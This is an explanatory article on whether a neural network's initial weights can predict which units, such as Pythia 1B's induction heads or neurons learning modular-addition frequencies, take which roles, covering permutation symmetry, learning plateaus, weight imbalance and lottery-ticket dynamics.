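# Can We Predict Which Parts of a Neural Network Will Learn a Behaviour?

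## Interchangeable units and what it would mean to predict their roles

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Its layers consist of units, such as neurons or attention heads. The units in a layer share one design, and before training they differ only in the random values of their adjustable numbers. After training they do different jobs, called their roles. Researchers can test how early it is possible to predict which unit will take which role.

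Pythia 1B is a small, openly published language model with 16 layers of 8 attention heads each. An attention head is a unit that, at each word of a text, draws information from selected earlier words. Counting from zero, head 4 of layer 4 finished training as the model's strongest induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) compared the attention this head paid to the word to be copied with what it would have paid if its attention were spread evenly. After about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the ratio was 1.0, meaning the head had no preference for that word. The ratio was 172 after 6.3 billion tokens and 182 at the end of training, after 300 billion. The eight heads in that layer started with different random numbers, which raises the question of whether those numbers could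 have been used to predict the outcome before training began.

AI safety researchers have a practical interest in predicting which parts of a network will learn a behaviour, because most checks on a model happen after training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes monitoring training for the circuits behind capabilities such as deception, as an early-warning system. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues for intervening during training, for instance by changing the data before a model has firmly memorized sensitive content. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider field, treats forecasting behaviour and intervening in training as two safety uses of the study of learning. In a small model, developers can monitor every head, so an early warning does not require knowing in advance where a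 behaviour will form. In a large model, predicting the location would narrow the search, and it might also let developers choose where the behaviour forms.

### From random numbers to an induction head

The network's adjustable numbers are called weights, and each one multiplies a signal passing between parts of the network. Random initialization sets the weights to random values before training. At each training step, the network predicts each next token in a batch of text, and a formula turns its errors into a single number, the loss. Calculus then gives the direction of change in each weight that would lower the loss, and each weight is moved slightly in that direction. Repeating this process is called gradient descent, and Pythia 1B was trained for 143,000 steps. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data, so researchers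 change the seed to get a second, independent run. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training.

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to it and sends the result through its outgoing weights. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. An attention head assigns each earlier position a share of its attention, with the shares adding up to one, and passes on a mixture of information in those proportions. Experts are larger units, small networks that sit in parallel within one layer. A component called the router sends each token to a few of them. OLMoE, another of the models in Xu's study, has 64 experts in a layer and uses 8 for each token.

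Researchers at Anthropic coined the name "induction head". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by behaviour. Given a text of the form [A][B] … [A], the head attends to the B and makes B more likely as the next token. The paper tests for this on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. To find B, the head needs to know that A came just before it, but an attention score depends only on what the two positions contain. A "previous-token head" in an earlier layer solves this by copying information about each token into the position after it. Induction heads therefore cannot form in the first layer of a standard model. Regular heads learn the mechanism during standard training, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, so any head in a suitable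 layer is a candidate.

### Swapping two neurons

A network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output is enough to show exactly what it means for units to be interchangeable. Let the inputs be 2 and 1.

| | Weights from the inputs | Value after ReLU | Weight to the output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 and −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.5 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The first neuron contributes 3 and the second 6, so the output is 3 + 6 = 9. If the two neurons are exchanged together with all their weights, the first contributes 6 and the second 3, and the output is still 9. Inputs of 1 and 3 give 0 + 13 before the swap and 13 + 0 after it. The outgoing weights have to move with the incoming ones, because exchanging only the incoming weights changes the output in the first example from 9 to 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11.

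This is called permutation symmetry. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) traces it to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen and states it for a layer of any width. The network computes W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ holds the incoming weights, W₂ holds the outgoing weights, and σ applies the same function to every neuron. If P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, then W₂P⁻¹σ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x), because reordering before σ gives the same result as reordering after it, and P⁻¹ then undoes the reordering.

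Attention heads have the same symmetry because a layer adds up their outputs, so moving a head with all its weights only reorders the sum, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows. The eight heads in each layer of Pythia 1B can be ordered in 40,320 ways, which gives roughly 5 × 10⁷³ equivalent arrangements of the weights over its 16 layers. Reordering experts also requires relabelling the router's outputs, and *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) shows that any isolated best solution with K experts has at least K! equivalent copies.

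"Head 4" is thus only a label. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that even when two models share the same design and data, there is no reason to expect a given head number to perform the same function in both. Since gradient descent treats relabelled networks alike, a role that exactly one head of eight takes will fall to each head number in one seed out of eight, on average. Any forecast therefore has to use the heads' initial weights, and if someone shuffles the heads before training, a sound method will predict the same role for the same weights under their new head number.

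### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, describe training as one operation applied repeatedly to the starting weights, with noise as the only other input. The noise comes from the choice of examples for each batch, random alterations of the data, and hardware irregularities (parallel chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently). It follows almost by definition that the starting weights and the order of the data determine the final network, as long as the random alterations and the hardware's behaviour are also held fixed.

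It is much harder to settle whether anyone can predict a unit's role from the initial weights and the data, without training. Training the network to the end and looking would always give the right answer, so the question is trivial unless the method must use far less computation than the full training run.

A forecaster might instead ask for a little training first. Naming a unit is then a forecast only if the unit does not already show the role. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit at a ratio of 50. Head 4 of layer 4 had a ratio of 3.9 after 1.1 billion tokens, so naming it then would have been a forecast. At the next checkpoint, 6.3 billion tokens or about 2% of the run, its ratio was 172, so naming it then would be early detection, which is useful but easier.

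The remaining possibility is that we can identify the unit only in hindsight, from the finished network. A paper's title can make this sound like prediction. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses the weights of trained models to compute a number for each head that reflects how closely its attention is tied to the model's encoding of word positions. In four models of 135 million to 7 billion weights, heads with low values tended to be induction heads (correlations between −0.55 and −0.74), and the ten strongest induction heads always lay in the lowest 7 to 30%. The method finds induction heads without running any text through the model, but it does not show whether the starting weights gave any indication of which heads these would be.

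### Why a fixed outcome can still resist forecasting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Determinism* treats determinism and predictability as logically unconnected for finite forecasters. Even when fixed laws determine an outcome, a forecaster may fail to predict it because they lack the computing power to apply those laws, or because the system magnifies small errors in their knowledge of its starting point.

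Early training is such a system. Kwok and colleagues copied a network, altered the copy, and trained both with identical noise. Altering a single weight near the start was enough to send the two to different solutions, while the same change later in training was not. A forecast that relies on an approximate description of the starting weights could fail for this reason alone. (Two different sets of final weights may still give the induction role to the same head, so the experiment does not show that roles are equally fragile.)

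A smaller experiment shows that prediction can be difficult even without chaos. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with three layers and one head per layer, in which an induction circuit could form in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. They varied the starting strength of two components, one from the layer 1–2 circuit and one from the layer 2–3 circuit, and recorded which circuit won. The initialization decided the winner, with sharp borders around the region where the layer 2–3 circuit won. The obvious rule, that a circuit wins when its own parts start out strong, fitted the layer 2–3 circuit but did poorly on the others. The layer 1–3 circuit gained from the strength of a component it does not contain. The layer 1–2 circuit seemed to need both components strong, perhaps because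 a strong layer 2–3 component holds back the competing layer 1–3 circuit. They call the mechanics "complex to predict", and they had to run the training to map which circuit won. Because each layer has only one head, the experiment also tests only which layers form the circuit, not which of several sibling heads takes on a role.

### Layer, unit, direction or time

A forecast can correctly predict when a head will take on a role but fail to predict which head it will be. Trott followed previous-token heads through nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, consistently across seeds and with small shifts by model size. Their location varied more, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Someone who knew the earlier seeds of that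 model could therefore have forecast the time for a new seed quite well and the layer to within two candidates, without looking at the initial weights, but this knowledge would not have helped them pick a head within the layer.

The values that a layer computes for a token can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions, called the activation space. A behaviour may correspond to a direction in this space, with many units each contributing a little, rather than to a single unit. But the coordinates used to describe a direction inside an attention head are arbitrary, just as the head's number is. Two sets of weights, the queries and the keys, jointly produce a head's attention, and Zhao and colleagues explain that one can transform the queries by any invertible matrix and make the compensating change to the keys without changing the attention. A forecast of a direction must therefore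 specify it relative to something outside the head, such as the activations that a chosen set of texts produces.

### What a fair test needs

The forecaster has to name a unit, or a short list of units, before the role appears. The measure of the role has to be fixed beforehand as well. For induction heads a standard one exists, and *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) writes it out. The model receives N = 1,000 tokens twice in a row, and the score is

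I = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1,

where a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. For a token in the second copy, position i − N holds its first occurrence and i − N + 1 the token that followed, so a perfect induction head scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over everything so far scores about 0.0007.

The cutoff matters as much as the formula because it sets the chance that a random pick succeeds, which is k/n if k of n heads count as correct. A researcher who chose the cutoff after seeing the results could therefore make a useless method look good. With Xu's cutoff of 50, 3 of the 128 heads in the finished Pythia 1B are induction heads, so a random pick succeeds 2.3% of the time. Xu also measured a noise level, the ratio that 99% of measurements at randomly chosen target positions stay below. If every head above that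 level counts, there are 33, and a random pick succeeds 26% of the time.

A method can also look accurate by finding only the right layer. Two of the three heads are in layer 7, so a method that found that layer and then guessed among its heads would be right one time in four, more than ten times the rate for guessing across the whole model. Comparison with random heads from the same layers controls for this. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), makes this comparison when it disables heads in finished models to see which ones matter, and the same control is suitable for forecasts.

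One trained network is not enough to test a prediction method, since a blind guess among eight heads is right one time in eight. Over ten seeds, blind guessing would name the right head five or more times with a probability of about 0.4%, so five out of ten is decent evidence that a method beats chance. That figure assumes a single method chosen in advance. If a researcher tries twenty unrelated formulas on the same ten seeds, the chance that at least one does this well by luck rises to about 9%, so the best formula then needs to be tested on new seeds.

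## How identical units come to differ

If someone reorders the units in a layer before training, training produces the same final network with its units in the new order. The proof takes a few lines. Write θ for the full list of weights, L(θ) for the loss, and P for a reordering that moves each unit together with its connections. Reordering leaves the network's output unchanged, so L(Pθ) = L(θ) for every θ. Differentiating both sides gives ∇L(Pθ) = P∇L(θ), so the gradient at the reordered weights is the original gradient in the new order. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then gives

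Pθ − η∇L(Pθ) = P(θ − η∇L(θ)).

The right-hand side is the ordinary result of the step, reordered. The same argument applies to every later step, and so to the whole of training.

Many developers of language models use Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second to get the step. Adam applies the same formula to every weight separately, so reordering the weights reorders their averages and steps in the same way. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves this for gradient descent and extends the proof to Adam, provided that the original and reordered networks train on the same batches. It suggests that the result probably fails for optimizers that are themselves trained networks. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free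 Neural Weight Generation* (Piven, Eitan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the loss at each step and the stopping rule must not depend on the order of the units. For example, a procedure that always switched off neuron 3 at step 100, whatever its weights, would break the symmetry.

It follows from the proof that two neurons with the same initial incoming and outgoing weights stay identical, because swapping them changes nothing at the start and therefore nothing at the end. Real computers are less exact than the proof assumes. *Is Feature Diversity Necessary in Neural Network Initialization?* (2019) describes an image classifier with almost all its weights set to zero and the rest to a single value per layer. Rounding errors on the graphics chip were enough to separate the units, and the network learned. A network with identical starting features in every layer also matched a conventionally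 initialized one, at over 95% accuracy, when the researchers randomly switched off 1% of units during training. This separation, which physicists call symmetry breaking, came entirely from noise during training, so the initial weights held no information about which of the identical units would take which role.

Normally the initial weights are random and different. Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher (2018), in *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs*, proved that if the weights in each layer start as independent draws from one distribution, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer does not change the probability of any outcome, after any number of training steps. So without knowing the initial weights, each neuron in a layer is equally likely to take a given role, just as each head in a layer of Pythia 1B is. The neurons do not remain independent during training, because they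 all respond to the same error, so what one neuron learns changes what is left for the others to learn.

### The plateau before specialization

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, gave one of the first exact accounts of how nearly identical neurons separate. They trained a "student" network on random inputs labelled by a fixed "teacher" network. Because they knew the teacher's weights, they could measure exactly what each student neuron had learned. In their main example, both networks had three hidden neurons with an S-shaped activation function, and training changed only the weights into the student's hidden neurons.

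Saad and Solla measured the overlap, which is the dot product of a student neuron's incoming weights with a teacher neuron's. The teacher's three weight vectors had length one and were at right angles to each other, so a student neuron whose weights exactly matched one of them would have an overlap of 1 with it and 0 with the other two. They started all the overlaps between 0 and 10⁻¹².

All nine overlaps between student and teacher neurons first rose to roughly the same value, so each student neuron approximated the same average of the three teacher neurons instead of matching a separate one. For K student and K teacher neurons, this value is 1/√(K(2K − 1)), or about 0.26 when K is 3. The error then stopped falling for a long time. In theory, the error on this plateau is 0.0203 for small learning rates.

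It ends because the balance is unstable. If a student neuron overlaps slightly more with one teacher neuron and slightly less with the others, training enlarges the difference. The growth is exponential, and the time in which the difference multiplies by e (about 2.7) is

τ = (π / 2K) × (2K − 1)^(1/2) × (2K + 1)^(3/2),

where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of training examples per input. For K = 3 and Saad and Solla's learning rate of 0.1, τ corresponds to about 217 examples per input. A difference of 10⁻¹² needs about 25 such periods to reach 0.1, while a difference of 10⁻⁶ needs about 12. A starting difference a million times larger thus shortens the wait by only a little more than half.

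To a first approximation, the growing differences do not affect the error, so the loss curve stays flat while the neurons separate. In this model, someone tracking the overlaps could therefore predict a neuron's future role before the loss visibly changed. Ordinary networks should leave such a plateau sooner than the example suggests, because random vectors with N inputs typically overlap by about 1/√N. For 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.03, which is far larger than 10⁻¹².

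The plateau also depends on the training rule. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada (2002) traced the plateau to permutation symmetry and found that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to escape it when the teacher's neurons resemble each other. Natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step for how strongly the weights affect the network's output, showed no plateau in the limit of low learning rates.

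### Lazy and rich learning

Saad and Solla's student neurons had to change direction to specialize, but networks do not always learn this way. In the "lazy" regime, the neurons' features barely move from their random starting values, and the network fits the data by slightly adjusting how it combines them. In the "rich" regime, the features change to suit the task.

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, treat the two regimes as ends of a spectrum. They measure a network's position on it with the neural tangent kernel, which for two inputs x and x′ is

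Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ) × (∂f(x′)/∂θₚ), summed over all weights θₚ,

where f is the network's output. The kernel gives the effect that a small training step on x′ has on the output for x. In lazy training it stays almost constant, so the network learns much as a fixed linear model would. In rich training it changes substantially.

Lazy training makes forecasting easy but not very useful, because a neuron ends up responding to nearly the same inputs as it did at the start. Its initial weights predict its final ones well, but it has not learned a new function. The induction head in Pythia 1B did learn one, so its training was rich rather than lazy.

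Researchers already knew that large initial weights push a network towards lazy learning and small ones towards rich learning. Kunin and colleagues showed that the relative size of the layers' weights matters too. They trained a wide ReLU student on data from a narrow ReLU teacher, keeping the overall scale of the weights small. The student's neurons lined up closely with the teacher's when the output weights started large and the incoming weights small, but did not line up when this was reversed.

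### Why imbalance sets the turning speed

The reason is visible in a single ReLU neuron with incoming weights w, of length ‖w‖, and output weight a. The direction of w determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the coefficient q = a·‖w‖ determines how strongly the neuron then affects the output. Doubling a and halving w changes neither the direction nor q, so the neuron computes the same function. The two versions differ only in their imbalance, δ = a² − ‖w‖².

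Training never changes this imbalance if its steps are infinitely small, an idealization known as gradient flow. Let B be the average, over all inputs, of the network's error multiplied by the neuron's response, with w scaled to length one. The gradient for a is then ‖w‖B, and the gradient for the length ‖w‖ is aB. It follows that

- a² changes at the rate 2a × (−‖w‖B) = −2a‖w‖B
- ‖w‖² changes at the rate 2‖w‖ × (−aB) = −2a‖w‖B.

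The two rates are equal, so δ stays at its initial value.

The neuron's turning speed does depend on δ. A large output weight magnifies the effect of any change in w, so the sideways push on w is proportional to a. The same push also turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one. The turning speed is therefore proportional to

a / ‖w‖ = (√(δ² + 4q²) + δ) / 2q.

The coefficient, by contrast, changes at a speed proportional to a² + ‖w‖², which does not depend on the sign of δ. Two neurons can therefore compute the same function and change their coefficients equally fast, but change direction at very different speeds.

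Kunin and colleagues call a start with positive δ "upstream", because the earlier layer learns faster, and a start with negative δ "downstream". The effect depends on the activation function. In a linear network, a strongly upstream start leads to lazy learning, in which w turns but the kernel hardly changes, because the large and nearly constant a² dominates it. A ReLU neuron is active for only some inputs, and that set changes as the neuron turns, which changes the kernel. Upstream starts can therefore speed up rich learning in ReLU networks, even though the weights move only a short distance. In further experiments, upstream starts made the early layers of image networks easier to interpret and reduced the data needed to learn hierarchical tasks. They also shortened the delay in "grokking", where a network memorizes its training examples long before it generalizes. These experiments changed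 the scale of whole layers, so they help explain how readily features form, but not which of several siblings learns a feature.

### Eight neurons that compute the same thing

Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, gave siblings different imbalances. The teacher is a single ReLU neuron with coefficient 1. The student has eight ReLU neurons, all pointing in the same direction, 45° away from the teacher's, and each with a coefficient of 1/8. One neuron has an imbalance of +32 and the other seven have −32. The formulas above give their starting weights:

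| | Output weight a | Length ‖w‖ | Coefficient q | Turning factor a/‖w‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron with δ = +32 | 5.66 | 0.022 | 0.125 | 256 |
| Each neuron with δ = −32 | 0.022 | 5.66 | 0.125 | 0.0039 |

At first, the neuron with positive imbalance turns about 65,000 times as fast as the others for the same error. It reaches the teacher's direction while the others have hardly turned. Its coefficient grows towards 1. The others still point in the wrong direction and contribute only error, so their coefficients shrink towards 0.

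The slower neurons never reach the teacher, because the error that turns them disappears first. If the error lasted, they could catch up with the fast neuron despite its early lead and share the feature. Once the fast neuron is close to the teacher, the loss decays exponentially, and Wang proves that the slow neurons' total turning over the rest of training is at most proportional to 1/D², where D is the size of the imbalance. Their output weights end up at zero but their incoming vectors are still about 5.66 long, so someone who looked only at incoming weights could easily mistake them for important neurons.

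As a control, Wang gave all eight neurons the same imbalance of +32. They remained identical, as symmetry requires. They aligned with the teacher together, and each kept its coefficient of 1/8.

Wang also compared single neurons to measure the effect of imbalance on speed. The time a neuron needs to align with the teacher is proportional to 1/D when its imbalance is +D and to D when its imbalance is −D, so the ratio of the two times grows as D². Simulations with D from 2 to 128 followed this rule.

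The main theorem covers networks with m student neurons, where m is at least two. The neurons must all start with coefficients of 1/m and the same direction, at most 60° from the teacher's. One neuron has imbalance +D and the rest have −D, where D must exceed a threshold that depends on m. Under gradient flow, the direction of the neuron with imbalance +D converges to the teacher's and its coefficient converges to 1, while every other coefficient converges to 0. Giving the positive imbalance to a different neuron changes which one learns the teacher, but not what the network initially computes. Wang proves the same result for gradient descent with small enough steps. In simulations on datasets of 512 to 8,192 examples, the neuron with the positive imbalance was the one that learned the teacher in every run.

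This is a true prediction, since a forecaster can identify the winner from the initial weights before training begins. It also shows that a forecaster may need to examine the weights. All eight neurons initially respond identically to every input, so recording their activity would not have revealed the winner.

However, the theorem covers only two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and one feature to learn. Wang's simulations with two features show that a neuron's starting direction matters as well as its imbalance. The initialization is also artificial. A common scheme for ReLU networks gives each incoming weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, ‖w‖² is then close to 2 for every neuron and typically varies by only about 0.09, while a² is tiny if the layer is wide. All the imbalances are therefore near −2, and no neuron starts with an advantage close to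 the one Wang built in.

Practical training methods weaken the effect further. Weight decay, which continually shrinks all weights, also shrinks δ exponentially but never reverses its sign. The conservation proof doesn't carry over to Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Wang shows that rescaling a neuron in a ReLU network of any depth without normalization layers changes its turning speed at that moment, but transformers normally have such layers. The theorem therefore proves that imbalance can decide which unit takes a role, but not how often it does so in ordinary networks.

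### Whether one unit takes the role or several share it

Earlier teacher–student studies had found both outcomes. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021), a student with four neurons learned from a teacher with two, and two student neurons settled on each teacher neuron. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2026) found that oversized restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn the probability distribution of their data, matched the teacher with only a subset of their units. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) linked the outcome to the activation function. With an S-shaped function, each teacher neuron got one student neuron and the surplus ones had nothing to learn, whereas in ReLU networks every student neuron kept some overlap with the teacher.

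In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025), Jarvis, Lee and colleagues argue that the starting weights matter more than the activation function. They chose initializations that made a ReLU student specialize sharply and kept a student with an S-shaped activation function from specializing, the reverse of the 2019 pattern.

Their explanation is a race. They consider a linear network with two hidden neurons, each forming a separate path from input to output. Each path has a conserved imbalance λ, defined in the same way as Wang's δ, and learns at a speed governed by

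k = √(4s² + λ²),

where s is the strength of the relationship between input and output that remains to be learned. Both paths work on the same error, so as the faster one learns, s shrinks for the slower one, which slows it down further. If the faster path finishes before the slower one gets going, a single neuron ends up with the whole task. If not, they share it. Jarvis and colleagues mapped the outcome for many pairs of positive imbalances and found a sharp transition. Raising the faster path's imbalance favoured a single winner, and raising the slower path's favoured sharing.

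They then tested nonlinear students with two neurons and a teacher with one, varying how unequal the two output weights were at the start. This inequality influenced specialization more than anything else they varied, for both ReLU and S-shaped neurons, although the overall scale of the weights mattered too.

A test on a more realistic network gave weaker support. Jarvis and colleagues trained a β-VAE, an image model, on pictures of simple 3D shapes. They started the first layers of its encoder with smaller weights and the last layer with correspondingly larger ones. The model's internal units then separated properties of the images more cleanly, with about the same reconstruction error. But the change applied to whole layers, so it did not test whether differences between sibling units decide which of them specializes. Jarvis and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

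A forecaster needs to know whether a role will be shared before trying to predict which unit will take it. In Wang's control network, all eight neurons carry an equal part of the feature, so naming one would be arbitrary, and disabling it would remove only an eighth of the feature. In the network with mixed imbalances, one neuron carries the whole feature. The two networks compute the same function before training and converge to the same function after it, so testing their inputs and outputs at either point could not show whether one neuron or all eight carry the feature.

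## How a small initial lead decides which unit learns a feature

Two units can start almost level and end far apart, depending on the law by which they grow. Let u be the strength of a unit's response to some feature, meaning a useful pattern in the data, and let two units start at 0.011 and 0.010. If strength grows as du/dt = u, the leader always stays 10% ahead, and its rival is at 0.91 when it reaches 1. If strength grows as du/dt = u², the solution is u(t) = 1 / (1/u(0) − t), and the same lead becomes elevenfold by time 90:

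| Time | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 0.092 | 0.050 | 1.8 |
| 90 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 11 |

Both laws arise because the network multiplies weights together, and gradient descent changes each factor of a product at a rate proportional to the product of the others. A ReLU neuron's effect on the output is the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight. If both equal u, each grows at a rate proportional to u. A neuron that squares its input uses the incoming weight twice, so the product has three factors and each grows at a rate proportional to u². The weights in a simplified attention head also grow at this rate, because it multiplies query, key and value weights.

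When two units grow exponentially, a difference in growth rate widens the ratio between their sizes over time, while a difference in starting size alone leaves that ratio unchanged. Suppose two units both start at 0.01 and one grows 10% faster because it already points in a more useful direction. When it reaches 1, the other is at 0.66. If both start at 0.000001, the other is at 0.28 by then. Smaller starting weights take longer to grow, which gives the faster unit more time to pull ahead.

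Neither law makes a lead permanent. The rival in the table would also reach 1, at time 99, if nothing stopped it. A lead decides which unit learns the feature when the leader finishes early enough to remove the error the rival was learning from, as in the race between two paths that Jarvis and colleagues described.

### The frequency that each neuron learns

Modular addition is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. With 23 as the modulus, 20 + 5 = 2. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on all pairs of numbers from 0 to 22. Each neuron has 23 incoming weights, one for each number, and 23 outgoing weights, one for each possible answer. It adds the incoming weights for the two numbers, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weights to raise or lower each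 answer's score.

A standard technique, the Fourier transform, rewrites any list of 23 numbers as a constant plus 11 cosine waves, with frequencies from 1 to 11. For one neuron, the waves at frequency k are

- α cos(2πkj/23 + φ) in the incoming weight for number j
- β cos(2πkj/23 + ψ) in the outgoing weight for answer j.

The magnitudes α and β are the heights of the waves, and the phases φ and ψ are their shifts. Each frequency has its own four values. A neuron's random initial weights contain all 11 frequencies, but after training each neuron had kept only one, the same for its incoming and outgoing weights. A neuron's role in this network is therefore its frequency, and the 512 neurons together covered all 11.

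A frequency helps only if its two phases fit together. The algebra is simplest if the neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU. For inputs x and y, squaring the sum of the two incoming waves produces a wave in x + y with phase 2φ. Multiplying this by the outgoing wave gives a vote for answer j that includes the term

cos(2πk(x + y − j)/23 + D), where D = 2φ − ψ.

If the misalignment D is 0, this term is largest at j = x + y, the right answer. If D is 180°, the neuron votes most strongly against the right answer. In the trained neurons D was close to 0. (The vote also includes misleading terms, which largely cancel when many neurons with different phases vote together.)

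He and colleagues then worked out how the waves change early in training. With p as the modulus, each frequency in each neuron follows

- dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D
- dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D
- dD/dt ≈ −p(4β + α²/β) sin D.

(The paper's main text prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but the proof in its appendix derives a plus.) The first two lines multiply two magnitudes, so growth is faster than exponential, as in the table above. Its speed depends on cos D. An aligned frequency grows at full speed, one at 90° does not grow, and one beyond 90° shrinks until its phases have turned enough to bring D below 90°. In the third line, D moves towards 0, and it moves faster as the magnitudes increase. No term connects different frequencies or different neurons, so each frequency in each neuron evolves independently.

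Suppose all the frequencies in a neuron start with the same magnitude, κ. He and colleagues prove that the one with the smallest misalignment, measured the short way around the circle, leads at every later time. Its lead over the others reaches any chosen size within a time of order log p / (pκ), except with a probability that shrinks as p grows. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism, a name borrowed from experiments on pruning networks.

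How far the leading unit gets ahead depends on the starting scale of the weights. If the 11 misalignments are random, the smallest is 15° on average and the next 30°. Solving the equations from those two values shows that when the leading unit has grown 100-fold, the second has grown about 35-fold, and when the leading unit has grown 1,000-fold, the second has grown only about 50-fold. The equations hold only while the weights are small, so a wide gap requires starting weights small enough to still be small after that much growth.

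The proof assumes squaring neurons, equal starting magnitudes, infinitely small training steps on the complete set of sums, and starting weights so small that the network gives every answer nearly the same probability. Under ordinary random initialization the magnitudes differ too, and He and colleagues observed, but did not prove, that the winner typically combines a comparatively large magnitude with a small misalignment. They illustrate this with the 11 frequencies of one neuron and with a grid of starting values trained for 10,000 steps. If one frequency starts larger and another better aligned, the theorem does not determine which will win, although a forecaster could still solve the equations for both.

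The argument is weaker for ReLU neurons than for squaring neurons. He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring in a trained network, and it still answered every sum correctly, so the finished solution works with either function. But a ReLU neuron has two factors instead of three, and its growth law is different. In another experiment with ReLU, neurons that started with one frequency kept it, apart from slight leakage into its multiples. Because those neurons started with no competing frequencies, the experiment could not test which frequency would become dominant.

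If its assumptions hold, this method predicts a particular neuron's role from the initial weights, whereas a random guess would be right one time in 11. Applied to every neuron, it also lists the neurons that will take each role. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, the average list contains about 47 neurons, so disabling any one of them would have little effect.

### The frequencies that a whole network keeps

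Every frequency survives somewhere in that network, but only a few survive in the one studied in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024). This second network turns each number into a list of 128 trainable values, called its embedding, and passes the embeddings of both numbers through two layers of 100 neurons. A random embedding contains every frequency at roughly similar strength. Under strong weight decay, training keeps three to five of them, and the others fade almost to nothing.

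To test whether starting strength decides which frequencies survive, Ding and colleagues trained 50 times from each of ten random embeddings, with new random weights in the later layers and new training data each time. The correlation between a frequency's starting strength and the share of runs in which it survived was 0.85. When they raised the strength of one arbitrary frequency far above the rest before training, it survived in nearly every run. When they lowered it far below the rest, it rarely survived.

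Starting strength therefore has a causal effect, but it does not fully determine which frequencies survive in a given run. The same embedding led to different survivors depending on the later layers and the data, so a forecast from the embedding alone is incomplete. Frequencies also depend on one another. A network restricted to one frequency could not do the task. With two, the error was still considerable, and with three it was almost zero. In another test, Ding and colleagues set all but two frequencies close to zero. The stronger of the two always survived, but some of the frequencies set close to zero sometimes grew back.

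They improved the forecast by adding a second measure, the speed at which each frequency's strength was changing at the fourth training step. A simple classifier using both measures separated survivors from losers with 83.8% accuracy, but predicting that no frequency will survive can be more accurate. With a modulus of 59, which they used in one experiment, there are 29 frequencies, and if four survive, that prediction is right for 86% of them. The 83.8% figure is good evidence only if the classifier was tested on similar numbers of survivors and losers. Even a perfect forecast of this kind would show which features the network will use but not which neurons will carry them.

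### Wider networks have more lucky neurons

Adding neurons raises the chance that at least one of them starts in a good position. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this effect for a task called sparse parity. The task can be pictured as n light switches, of which only k are connected to a bulb, and flipping any one of those k toggles it. The network is trained on random settings of all the switches and the resulting state of the bulb, and has to learn to predict the bulb from the switches. This is hard because any group of fewer than k switches is uncorrelated with the bulb, so finding only some of the connected switches doesn't improve the network's predictions.

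Edelman and colleagues started each neuron with connections to s switches chosen at random from n. The chance that these include all k relevant switches is roughly (s/n)^k. With 50 switches, 4 of them relevant, and 11 connections per neuron, the exact formula gives a chance of about 1 in 700. A network of 1,000 neurons has a 76% chance of containing at least one neuron connected to all 4, and a network of 5,000 almost certainly contains one.

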